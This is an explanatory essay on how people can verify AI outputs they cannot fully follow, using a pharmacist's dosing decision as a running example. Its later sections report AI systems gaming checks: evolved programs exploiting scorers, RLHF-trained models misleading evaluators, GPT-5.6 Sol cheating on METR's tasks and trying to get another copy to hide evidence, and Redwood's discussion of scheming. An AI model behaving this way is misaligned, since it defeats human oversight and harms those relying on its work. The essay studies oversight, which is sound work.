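Reasons that she can check help her discriminate only if wrong outputs fail the check more often than right ones. Suppose the reason holds up for 180 of the system's 190 right outputs and 15 of its 50 wrong ones, and she accepts an output only when its reason holds up. She would accept about 95% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones, so her discrimination would be about 65 points, and 208 of the 240 patients would get the right dose. But if the reason also held up for 45 of the 50 wrong outputs, only 184 patients would get the right dose, fewer than the 190 who would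 if she always deferred.

A selective note could give a true reason for a wrong dose. It might report the kidney result correctly but leave out a drug interaction that calls for a higher dose. Checking the cited line wouldn't reveal the omission, so she would still have to look for evidence against the dose. The risk is greater if a developer has trained the system to give reasons that people find persuasive.

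Some explanations avoid part of this problem because they are the calculation itself. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short program, and running the program produces the answer. The program shows how the answer was actually computed, although the model may have translated the question badly. A dosing system built this way would show which weight it had used, so the pharmacist could spot that it was last year's. The method doesn't work for questions that can't be turned into code.

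There is little direct evidence that checkable explanations help people tell errors from better answers. The experts in Amazon's DeepFact project did improve, which fits the idea, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI's evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalyses earlier work in which simple procedures seemed to help people verify the output of more capable AI models. It concludes that the people probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

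For an explanation to help, people also have to check it. Google's AI Overviews summarise web pages and link to them, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites a 2026 study in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked a link to verify the summary, even though clicking takes almost no effort. Most searches matter much less than a drug dose, so a pharmacist would presumably check more often.

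For a business strategy or an essay, there may be no source to check. The evaluators in the experiment by Lane and colleagues had much the same problem, because they couldn't look up whether an early-stage idea would work. According to Okoone, the researchers propose testing systems that give reasons both for and against a proposal. In the pharmacist's case, such a system would write a note giving the best case for 40 mg alongside the case for 20 mg.

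## How can an output be checked when its reasoning cannot be followed?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes most people several minutes with pencil and paper, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. It doesn't matter whether whoever suggested 83 and 97 calculated them or guessed. Similarly, the pharmacist wouldn't need the system's reasoning if she had another way to check whether 20 mg is right.

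### Could you check work you couldn't do?

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), the researcher John Wentworth doubts that people can reliably outsource thinking they couldn't have done themselves. He was discussing alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Jonathan Paulson replied in the comments that the argument proves far too much. He wrote that people outsource thinking all the time because it is very often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it.

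Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually works for other reasons. The client could have done the job, or is buying something standard, such as a simple will, or only needs to impress people who can't judge the result. Placebos easily fool patients, but doctors have some idea of what should work, so they can partly check each other. Paulson objected that no single person, including Tim Cook, could design an iPhone. Wentworth replied that the person in charge only has to be able to do each piece of the work, and guessed that Steve Jobs basically could.

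Both men use examples, and one of Wentworth's supports both sides. His uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to make an app to track customers, and the app was slow and buggy. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that noticing this doesn't require knowing how to program. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle still couldn't pick out a competent developer. Although the uncle could see that the app was slow, he might not have noticed that it would lose his records if the phone ran out of space.

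The commenter DirectedEvolution suggested asking how easy the result is to evaluate. Anyone could see that astronauts had landed on the moon and come back, and a conventional trial could show that a new vaccine worked. Louis XV had the money to reward whoever invented a smallpox vaccine, but at the time there was no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

Whether there is a test for the property you care about explains the examples better than whether the client could have done the work. The pharmacist can work out doses herself, so she is better placed than Wentworth's uncle, but if she just repeats her calculation she may repeat her mistake, so she needs a check that could give a different result.

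### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest checks are for mathematical proofs written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A computer can confirm that each step of such a proof follows from the ones before, even if no human can follow the whole argument. Proofs as mathematicians usually write them are harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes ten research-level problems on which it is hard to establish that a proof is correct without expert review.

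On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, produced largely by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI's much smaller August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had come with proofs formalised in Lean.

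OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

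Those 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but like Epoch AI's early figure for its mathematics benchmark, this covers only problems that someone has already noticed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI tool, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on prominent mathematical problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived revision. The account comes from the tool makers' side, and eleven prominent papers aren't a random sample. Still, the result suggests that 2.4% is too low an estimate of the share of manuscripts with nontrivial mistakes, and that many such mistakes don't overturn the theorem.

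Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects much the same of the October release. According to Infobae, he thinks most of the results will prove correct or fixable, but some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean check. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would make it easier to judge the model's track record.

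A Lean file is useful as a check only if someone compiles it. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 groups, mostly on famous problems. Xie initially labelled the main result as formalised in 19 of them, but didn't compile any of the Lean code. Some of the results also depend on other manuscripts that nobody has verified.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A Lean check certifies the theorem and proof as written in Lean, which may differ from those in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof of this fact and asked for a Lean version of the same argument. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and this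 product equals −1.

The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The successful check reliably showed that the theorem was true, but anyone who took it as evidence for the original argument would have been misled.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One bound in OpenAI's paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five, so the theorem is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

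A mistake in the statement is worse, because the computer then certifies the wrong theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people had translated into Lean and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In 7 other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The researchers reviewed the AI findings by hand and corrected the problems before releasing the dataset.

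In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by a critic, argues that the Lean code proves only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the related prize problem does not accept this kind without further properties. If the critic is right, the announcement could be misleading even if the code has no errors.

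A committee of physicists assessed the material before releasing it. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, by the same critic, the committee's assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material mainly checked that the Lean statements matched the prose claims. People still have to make that comparison, but it is much less work than following a 1,147-page proof.

The check also relies on the proof's axioms and on Lean itself. Rute (2025) warned in a discussion among Lean users that each added axiom makes a proof much harder to trust, because Lean accepts axioms without proof. He also worried that an AI system could exploit a quirk in Lean to make a bad proof look sound, though this had been rare so far.

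DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and absorbing it, and that hundreds of unreadable proofs use up the limited attention this takes. This is a stronger objection to releasing 722 manuscripts at once than to relying on a theorem that has passed a Lean check. An engineer who only needs the theorem to be true can use it without understanding the proof, but a mathematician who wants to extend the proof has to understand it.

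Such a proof could at best show that the software follows its dosing rule. It could not show that 20 mg is right for the patient, because the rule or the recorded weight could be wrong.

### Tests and later outcomes

Tests run a program on particular inputs and compare the results with what they should be. Suppose an AI system has rewritten the hospital's program for calculating infusion rates, and nobody can read all the new code. The hospital could run the old and new programs on the same 300 charts. If the programs gave different rates for 1% of all charts, there would be only about a 5% chance that a random 300 would all match:

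0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So 300 matches make a fault that common unlikely. But if the programs differed on only one chart in 10,000, the hospital would have a 97% chance of missing the difference. It could improve its chance of finding such a difference by adding charts that are likely to cause trouble, such as those with missing weights or newborn patients. Even then, a match shows only that the two programs agree, and both may be wrong. Tests can also be wrong, like the ones in the programming benchmark that rejected correct solutions.

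For many decisions, the closest thing to a test is the outcome. How much the pharmacist learns from it depends on how much outcomes differ between right and wrong doses. Suppose 90% of patients do well on the right dose and 70% do well on a wrong one. If her patient does well on 20 mg, the chance that the dose was right rises only from 79% to 83%. If the patient does badly, it falls to 56%. She would probably learn more by measuring the drug level in the patient's blood, because that level depends more directly on the dose.

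Results from many patients are more informative. If the hospital randomly assigned patients to the system's dose or the pharmacist's whenever the two disagreed, it could find out whose doses worked better. The result would come too late for today's patient, and assigning doses at random may raise ethical objections.

### Mixing in cases with known answers

The hospital could test the system without waiting for outcomes if it has old charts for which the panel of specialists has agreed on a dose. It could mix 100 of them into the system's regular cases, without marking them as tests. The results would show how accurate the system is after last month's update on the kinds of patients the hospital chose. This wouldn't directly check the 20 mg dose, and it would overstate the system's accuracy if the system had seen those charts in training.

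The same method can show how well people or other AI systems catch mistakes. Suppose the hospital plants 20 wrong doses in a test batch of charts, and a reviewer finds 15 of them along with 30 mistakes that were already there. If she finds both kinds equally often, she has found 75% of the existing mistakes, so there were about 40 and about 10 remain. But if she finds only half of the existing mistakes, because they are subtler than the planted ones, there were 60 and 30 remain.

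*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open-source language models, raises this problem for AI systems that review mathematics papers. It calls planting errors effective, but warns that the errors can be ones that wouldn't come up in practice. AI models also tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols. A model could therefore find every planted error and still be a poor reviewer if it also flagged dozens of typos.

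### Running the system again

The pharmacist could also ask the system for the dose again. If it returns 20 mg and then 40 mg from the same chart, its answer is unstable and she has good reason to check further. If it returns 20 mg both times, this rules out some kinds of mistake but not others.

Of the 240 disagreements, the system is right in 190 and wrong in 50. Suppose 30 of the wrong doses come from a persistent error, such as last year's weight in the chart, and will recur on every run. The other 20 are random slips, each with a one in ten chance of recurring on a new run. If right answers always recur, a second run will repeat 190 right answers, 30 persistent errors and about 2 random slips. If the system gives 20 mg again on the second run, the chance that this dose is right therefore rises from 79% to 86%.

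A hundred more runs would leave it at about 86%, because they can't remove the 30 fixed mistakes. With software that always gives the same output for the same input, she would learn nothing even from the second run.

### Changing one input

To look for a fixed mistake, she can change a value in the chart and see whether the dose changes as it should. She would do this in a test copy so that nobody treats the patient from a false record. Suppose the kidney result is a low 25. If she changes it to 90 and the dose rises to 40 mg, the kidney result probably accounts for the cut. If the dose stays at 20 mg, she should look for another cause.

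She could then replace last year's weight with today's, or change the bed number, which shouldn't affect the dose. If the new bed number changed the dose, the system might be mixing up patients' records. For a drug that the kidneys clear, a worse kidney result shouldn't raise the dose. She can recognise these faults without knowing the right dose.

Changing one fact at a time can mislead her when either of two facts would have been enough to produce the same dose. If the patient's age alone would also have led to 20 mg, the dose will stay at 20 mg after she changes the kidney result, and she may wrongly conclude that the system didn't use that result. She can test for this by changing both facts at once.

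A sensible response doesn't show that the dose is right. If the system halves the dose when the kidney result falls below 30 but should do so only below 20, it will still respond in the right direction, and her patient at 25 will get too little. She can still learn from the test which rule to look up, and she gets evidence of what affected the dose without relying on the system's own explanation.

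### When two systems agree

Suppose the pharmacist asks a second AI system, from another company, and it also returns 20 mg. How reassuring this is depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Take two systems that are each wrong 10% of the time, on a question with 1,000 equally likely wrong answers. If they err independently, the chance that they give the same wrong answer is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

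Suppose two systems answer the same question independently, each is wrong 10% of the time, and when both are wrong, their answers match once in 1,000 times. Both are right in 81% of cases, so when they agree, they are wrong only about once in 81,000 times. Now suppose that in 1% of cases a shared error, such as an outdated weight in a chart they both use, leads both to the same wrong answer, while each is still wrong 10% of the time overall. They now share a wrong answer in about one case in 100, a thousand times as often as before, and when they agree, they are wrong about once in 83 times.

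Agreement between two systems is also weaker evidence that an answer is right when there are few possible answers. If there were only four plausible wrong doses, two systems that each erred 10% of the time, independently, would give the same wrong dose once in 400 cases.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared AI models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. Models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions, and models that got more than 60% right disagreed on 16% to 38%. Yang and Wang conclude that equally accurate models make different mistakes. That is a reason to consult a second model, but a disagreement rate doesn't directly measure how often two models make the same mistake.

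The rate at which two models disagree, combined with their accuracy, limits how independent their errors can be. Suppose each model answers 70% of the questions correctly. If their errors were independent, exactly one model would be right on 42% of the questions, so they would disagree on at least 42%. If they disagree on only 38%, they must tend to make errors on the same questions.

If the two disagreed on only 16% of questions, they would agree on 84 in every 100. Each is right on only 70, so they would give the same wrong answer on at least 14, and they would be right at most 83% of the time when they agreed. If their errors were independent and each question had nine equally likely wrong options, they would be right 98% of the time when they agreed. A more accurate pair could disagree on 16% and share fewer mistakes, so these figures illustrate what the rates can imply and are not measured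 correlations.

Several models can also agree that an effect exists without getting its size right. Yang and Wang had eight models grade essays from a trial of a literacy programme that involved 5,494 American schoolchildren. The programme appeared to help whichever model's grades were used, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, all below the 0.44 estimated from human graders' scores. The models may have shared a bias, but the gap may also have come from random grading errors, which shrank the estimate in a simulation in the same paper.

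Repeated AI checks can also miss the same mistake. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one that affected three places. If each round had an independent one in four chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only about 3% of the time. Either each round's chance was lower than that, or the rounds tended to miss the same thing.

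This is one case, and the people describing it had reason to pick one that made their tool look good. But it suggests that how a checker works can matter more than how many times someone runs it. For the pharmacist, a second system that reads the weight from the same chart doesn't help confirm that the weight is right. A system that uses a fresh weighing would be a better check, even if it were less accurate overall.

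### Weaker judges and specific objections

When a system is better at a task than anyone available to check it, one approach is to have AI systems debate or criticise its answer, so that a weaker judge only has to decide on specific objections. In OSVerify, for example, one AI agent breaks a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and a second agent judges whether each is substantial, minor or not an error. The idea is that an error is easier to confirm than to find.

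*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports tests of this method that used deliberately weak models to imitate problems too hard for a judge to assess reliably. The table shows the share of wrong solutions that the model gpt-oss-120b rejected while rejecting at most 5% of right ones.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
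| Vote among 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Propose errors, then judge each one | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a specially trained judge | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the only way to stay within the 5% limit was to pass every solution. Repetition with voting helped a lot, but looking for specific errors helped more, even with the same amount of computing. On Hard2Verify, adding OSVerify's second agent to a debate between AI systems raised the share of wrong solutions rejected from 71.2% to 80.8%, with no right solutions rejected.

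The method did worst on FirstProof-Eval, which uses research problems. Even with the trained judge, it passed more than a third of the wrong solutions. That set has only 35 right solutions, so the 5% limit let the method reject only one of them, and the figures could change noticeably with a larger set. On Hard2Verify, training the judge made the result slightly worse.

Repairing one error can also leave others in place or create new ones. In another case from the notes, OSVerify found a major error in an AI-drafted proof. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

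Objections, like explanations, help most when a reader can check them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the prominent results in the October release, called it "a serious hallucination". The article doesn't establish whether it was, and a reader can't do much with the verdict alone.

The pharmacist could ask a second system for its most specific objection to 20 mg, and then to 40 mg. Suppose a dose checker rejected about 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, as OSVerify's untrained version did on Putnam100. Over her 240 disagreements, the system's answer would be right about 92% of the time when the checker passed it and 21% when the checker rejected it. A rejection would therefore change her estimate much more than a pass.

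## What changes if the output was shaped to pass inspection?

A pass from the hypothetical dose checker raised the chance that the system's dose was right from 79% to about 92%. Suppose the vendor now trains the system by rewarding it for every dose that passes the same checker. This training favours right doses, which mostly pass, but it also favours any wrong dose that passes. In time, most of the remaining mistakes will be ones the checker can't catch. If the checker comes to pass 90% of the wrong doses instead of 30%, a pass will raise the chance only from 79% to 80%.

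Track records have a similar weakness. When the pharmacist uses one to judge today's dose, she assumes that the system still makes the same kinds of mistakes as those in the record. Training for approval undermines that assumption because it removes only the mistakes people notice.

How much this matters depends on who judged the doses. The 95% came from specialists who saw the whole chart, so it still measures how often the system is right, at least for the version they tested. If the hospital had instead counted the doses that pharmacists accepted, it would have counted every convincing mistake as a right answer.

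### More convincing mistakes

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer approves, and *r* the share of right outputs that she approves. Then:

share of approved outputs that are wrong = e·w / [e·w + (1 − e)·r]

Suppose the system gets the dose wrong in 50 of 1,000 plans, and a reviewer approves 90% of the 950 correct doses, or 855. The table shows what happens as the 50 wrong doses become more convincing.

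| Wrong doses she approves | Share of all doses approved | Wrong doses among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (15 doses) | 87.0% | 1.7% |
| 80% (40 doses) | 89.5% | 4.5% |
| 90% (45 doses) | 90.0% | 5.0% |

The system makes 50 mistakes in every row, but the reviewer approves nearly three times as many of them in the second row as in the first. Her overall approval rate also rises, so a manager who watched only that number would think the system had improved. In the last row, she approves right and wrong doses equally often, so her approval is no evidence that a dose is right.

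Training for approval may make a surprising answer slightly more believable. If the vendor rewards the system whenever pharmacists leave its dose unchanged, the system can easily earn the reward by returning the dose they expect. Its mistakes will then tend to be on plans where it agrees with the pharmacist. Such training would have pushed the system towards the expected 40 mg, so its answer of 20 mg is slight evidence for the lower dose. This doesn't hold if the reward was for something else, such as shorter hospital stays, or if the system has learned to write notes that persuade pharmacists to accept its doses.

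### Searches that found inventions and loopholes

*Gaming* a check means scoring well on it without doing what it was meant to measure. Even a simple system can do it. In digital evolution, a computer makes copies of a program or design with small random changes, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such searches surprising the researchers who ran them.

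MIT Lincoln Labs tried one of these searches on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and its competitors.

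In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator scored a violent stop as perfectly gentle.

The same kind of search also produced real inventions. One team evolved gaits that a six-legged robot could use after damage, including some that used certain feet less than others. The researchers thought it impossible to walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search produced a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

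Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with what looked like too few rules. The experimenters suspected a bug and tested the solution on every possible case, and it was right every time. It needed fewer rules because it used the order in which the software evaluated them.

Feldt and Hodjat both had results that looked too good to be true, but only Feldt's was an exploit. The difference wasn't visible in the scores, so Feldt had to look at how the simulator calculated forces, and Hodjat's team had to test every case.

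Some results were correct only under narrow conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that distinguished two signals perfectly, but it relied on quirks of one chip and worked only at the temperature of his lab. More tests on that chip in the same room would not have revealed either limitation.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose again, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs he used in the test.

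Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and some organisms now performed those tasks only half the time, which gave them a 50% chance of passing the test. His system deleted the mutants that copied quickly under test conditions and the others survived, so the organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often such searches produce exploits rather than inventions.

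### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Further training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes mistakes harder to spot.

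In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one, which they could run on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

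The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs. It covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases can't be due to the model making more mistakes.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
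| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, while accuracy barely improved. On the programs, evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they were not simply trying less hard.

After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students evaluating it relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs written before the training typically failed the first of these tests, but some written after it passed them all. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the students wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58% for the program written before training.

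Wen and colleagues rewarded programs using a proxy for human ratings, which they chose because students in a pilot study tended to check programs with a few simple tests. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the difference between appearing correct and being correct.

If the pharmacist's reviewer approved 48% of wrong doses instead of 30%, roughly the change the experiment found for programs, the share of wrong doses among those she approved would rise from 1.7% to 2.7%. For a system that was wrong half the time, the same change would raise that share from 25% to 35%. The experiment used models that are small by today's standards, and its evaluators had limited time, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a hospital.

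Wen and colleagues also tried a method that had almost perfectly detected flaws other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. On their own model's mistakes, it did little better than guessing. Testing with planted wrong doses could mislead the hospital in a similar way, because nobody has selected the planted mistakes for looking right.

### A score that depends on how you count cheating

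METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, ran into a related problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

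Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

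Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe minimum, because METR may have missed some of the cheating and counted those attempts as successes. The estimate could also be too low, since METR counted the cheating it found as failure and Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol wasn't significantly beyond other leading models on software and research tasks.

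METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

For example, suppose a model has 100 faults and inspectors find half of them. In the next model, they find only 10. It may have 20 faults, of which they still find half, or it may still have 100, of which they now find a tenth. Inspectors can't tell which is true from the count alone, but faults that users discover later might help.

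This reasoning could make any result look alarming, so a suspicion that faults are hidden needs its own evidence. Some comes from METR, which says the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Questions nobody can check

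The pharmacist's hospital can eventually find many convincing mistakes by asking a panel or measuring drug levels. Some questions may have no such check. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about what would have to be true before people could defer to AI systems on work that is very hard to check. This is mainly the work of managing the risks of AI itself, such as deciding on a strategy or making the next generation of systems safe.

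Redwood argues that the systems must not be *scheming*, which means strategically working against the people who rely on them while appearing to cooperate. A scheming system could do well on tests to look trustworthy. The post mostly assumes that somebody has ruled out scheming by other means, so its proposed tests can't establish that a system isn't scheming.

The systems would also need good judgment in fields where they get little or no feedback. Ben, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, suggests testing whether AI systems have the reasoning habits people would want in a trusted adviser. That could help, but if developers trained systems to pass such a test, the systems could learn to pass it without having those habits.

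Finally, the systems must faithfully try to do what people want on tasks nobody can check, even when those tasks are very different from the ones used in training and testing. A system that was careful only when somebody could check its work would fail this condition even if it wasn't scheming.

Redwood suggests aiming for judgment on par with top human experts, sustained over work that would take people decades, but says it doesn't really know what level would be enough.

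Developers can get evidence by testing systems in similar fields where people can check the work. For example, they could leave string theory results out of a system's training data and see whether it can reach them by itself. They could also train systems with deliberately weaker supervision and have better judges evaluate them. The vendor could train one dosing system on students' judgments and another on specialists'. If the panel found them equally accurate, that would be some evidence that accuracy didn't depend much on the quality of the inspection.

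Redwood warns that developers may overfit to these tests by adjusting a system until it passes. Suppose a vendor builds 100 dosing systems that are each right 90% of the time and tests each on 100 charts. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will score 97 or higher. A hospital that bought the top scorer might expect 97% accuracy and get 90%. Testing the system on new charts would probably reveal this, but such a test requires known answers, which aren't available for a question nobody can check.

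A common objection to deferring is that AI safety experts disagree strongly, so good judgment in this field must be very hard. Redwood mostly rejects this because it thinks mistakes of judgment within the range of reasonable experts would often slow the work rather than ruin it, and because human researchers doing the same work would have the same problem. It also suggests combining several ways of reasoning. One reader replied that the experts don't do this themselves, since each acts on their own view.

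Redwood takes the weakness of human judges more seriously. In philosophy, for instance, judges may not reach a highly accurate verdict even with more effort, so a system that developers adjust to satisfy them might imitate their mistakes. Checking a project that would take people several years might also take many months or years.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly argues that systems smarter than their overseers may have faults too subtle for people to catch. It argues that this hasn't really been a problem yet, because people can still check what current models do. It is less clear that people can check the mathematics OpenAI released in October, since more than half of the main results had no Lean proof.

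There is some evidence that current systems don't meet Redwood's conditions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, reports that AI systems seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check and often appear to bluff. These are one researcher's impressions of models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models may behave differently.

The online discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quotes a fictional scenario about an AI system that is "only honest about things the training process can verify". One participant doubts that current systems scheme or deliberately work out how to score well in training. Even without doing either, a system could learn to be careful only where training checked its work, as Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his test without understanding it.

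Redwood has no established way to estimate the chance that deferring would go well. The February post includes a guess, marked with a question mark, that if the first systems people defer to are good enough, they would probably have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks, given a little time. Most of the difficulty is in finding out whether those systems are good enough.

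## When is it right to overrule a system without being certain?

The pharmacist has to write a dose today, even if no one can show that AI systems deserve deference in general. When she and the system disagree, the system is right about 79% of the time. In the 230 disagreements where one of the two doses is right, the system is right in 190 (82.6%) and she is right in 40.

If the two possible mistakes were equally harmful, she should accept the 20 mg because it is probably right. But with many drugs, too much is far more dangerous than too little, or the other way round. Let *p* be the probability that the system is right, L1 the loss from accepting a wrong change, and L2 the loss from rejecting a right one. If she accepts, her expected loss is (1 − p) × L1. If she overrules, it is p × L2. Accepting is therefore better when:

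p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

With equal losses, this threshold is one half. Only the ratio of the losses matters, so she just has to judge how many times worse one mistake is than the other, without putting a price on a patient's health.

Suppose an overdose of the drug can damage the heart, while an underdose leaves the patient in some pain. If wrongly cutting the dose does 20 units of harm and wrongly keeping it at 40 mg does 100, the threshold for accepting the cut is 20/120, or about 17%. She should therefore accept the cut even if she thinks it has only a 30% chance of being right, and she can still believe that 40 mg was probably correct. For much the same reason, people leave a building when the fire alarm rings even if they doubt there is a fire.

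If the drug instead prevents epileptic seizures, an underdose is the greater danger and the two losses swap. The threshold rises to 83.3%, just above the system's 82.6%.

| Main danger | Threshold | Expected loss if she accepts 20 mg | Expected loss if she keeps 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose (L1 = 20, L2 = 100) | 0.167 | 3.5 | 82.6 |
| Underdose (L1 = 100, L2 = 20) | 0.833 | 17.4 | 16.5 |

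In the second row, she should overrule the system even though it is nearly five times as likely to be right as she is. But if its chance of being right were 84% instead of 82.6%, she should accept its dose. With the chance this close to the threshold and no further evidence, it hardly matters which dose she picks.

The formula is easy to abuse. Someone who has already decided to keep 40 mg can always imagine a loss large enough to justify it. It would be safer for the hospital to set the losses for each drug before anyone knows which dose those losses will favour.

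### What a check is worth

With a perfect check, the pharmacist would always choose correctly and lose nothing. In the seizure example, her best choice without a check has an expected loss of 16.5, so a perfect check is worth up to 16.5 units. In the overdose example, the check is worth at most 3.5 units, because accepting the cut is already fairly safe.

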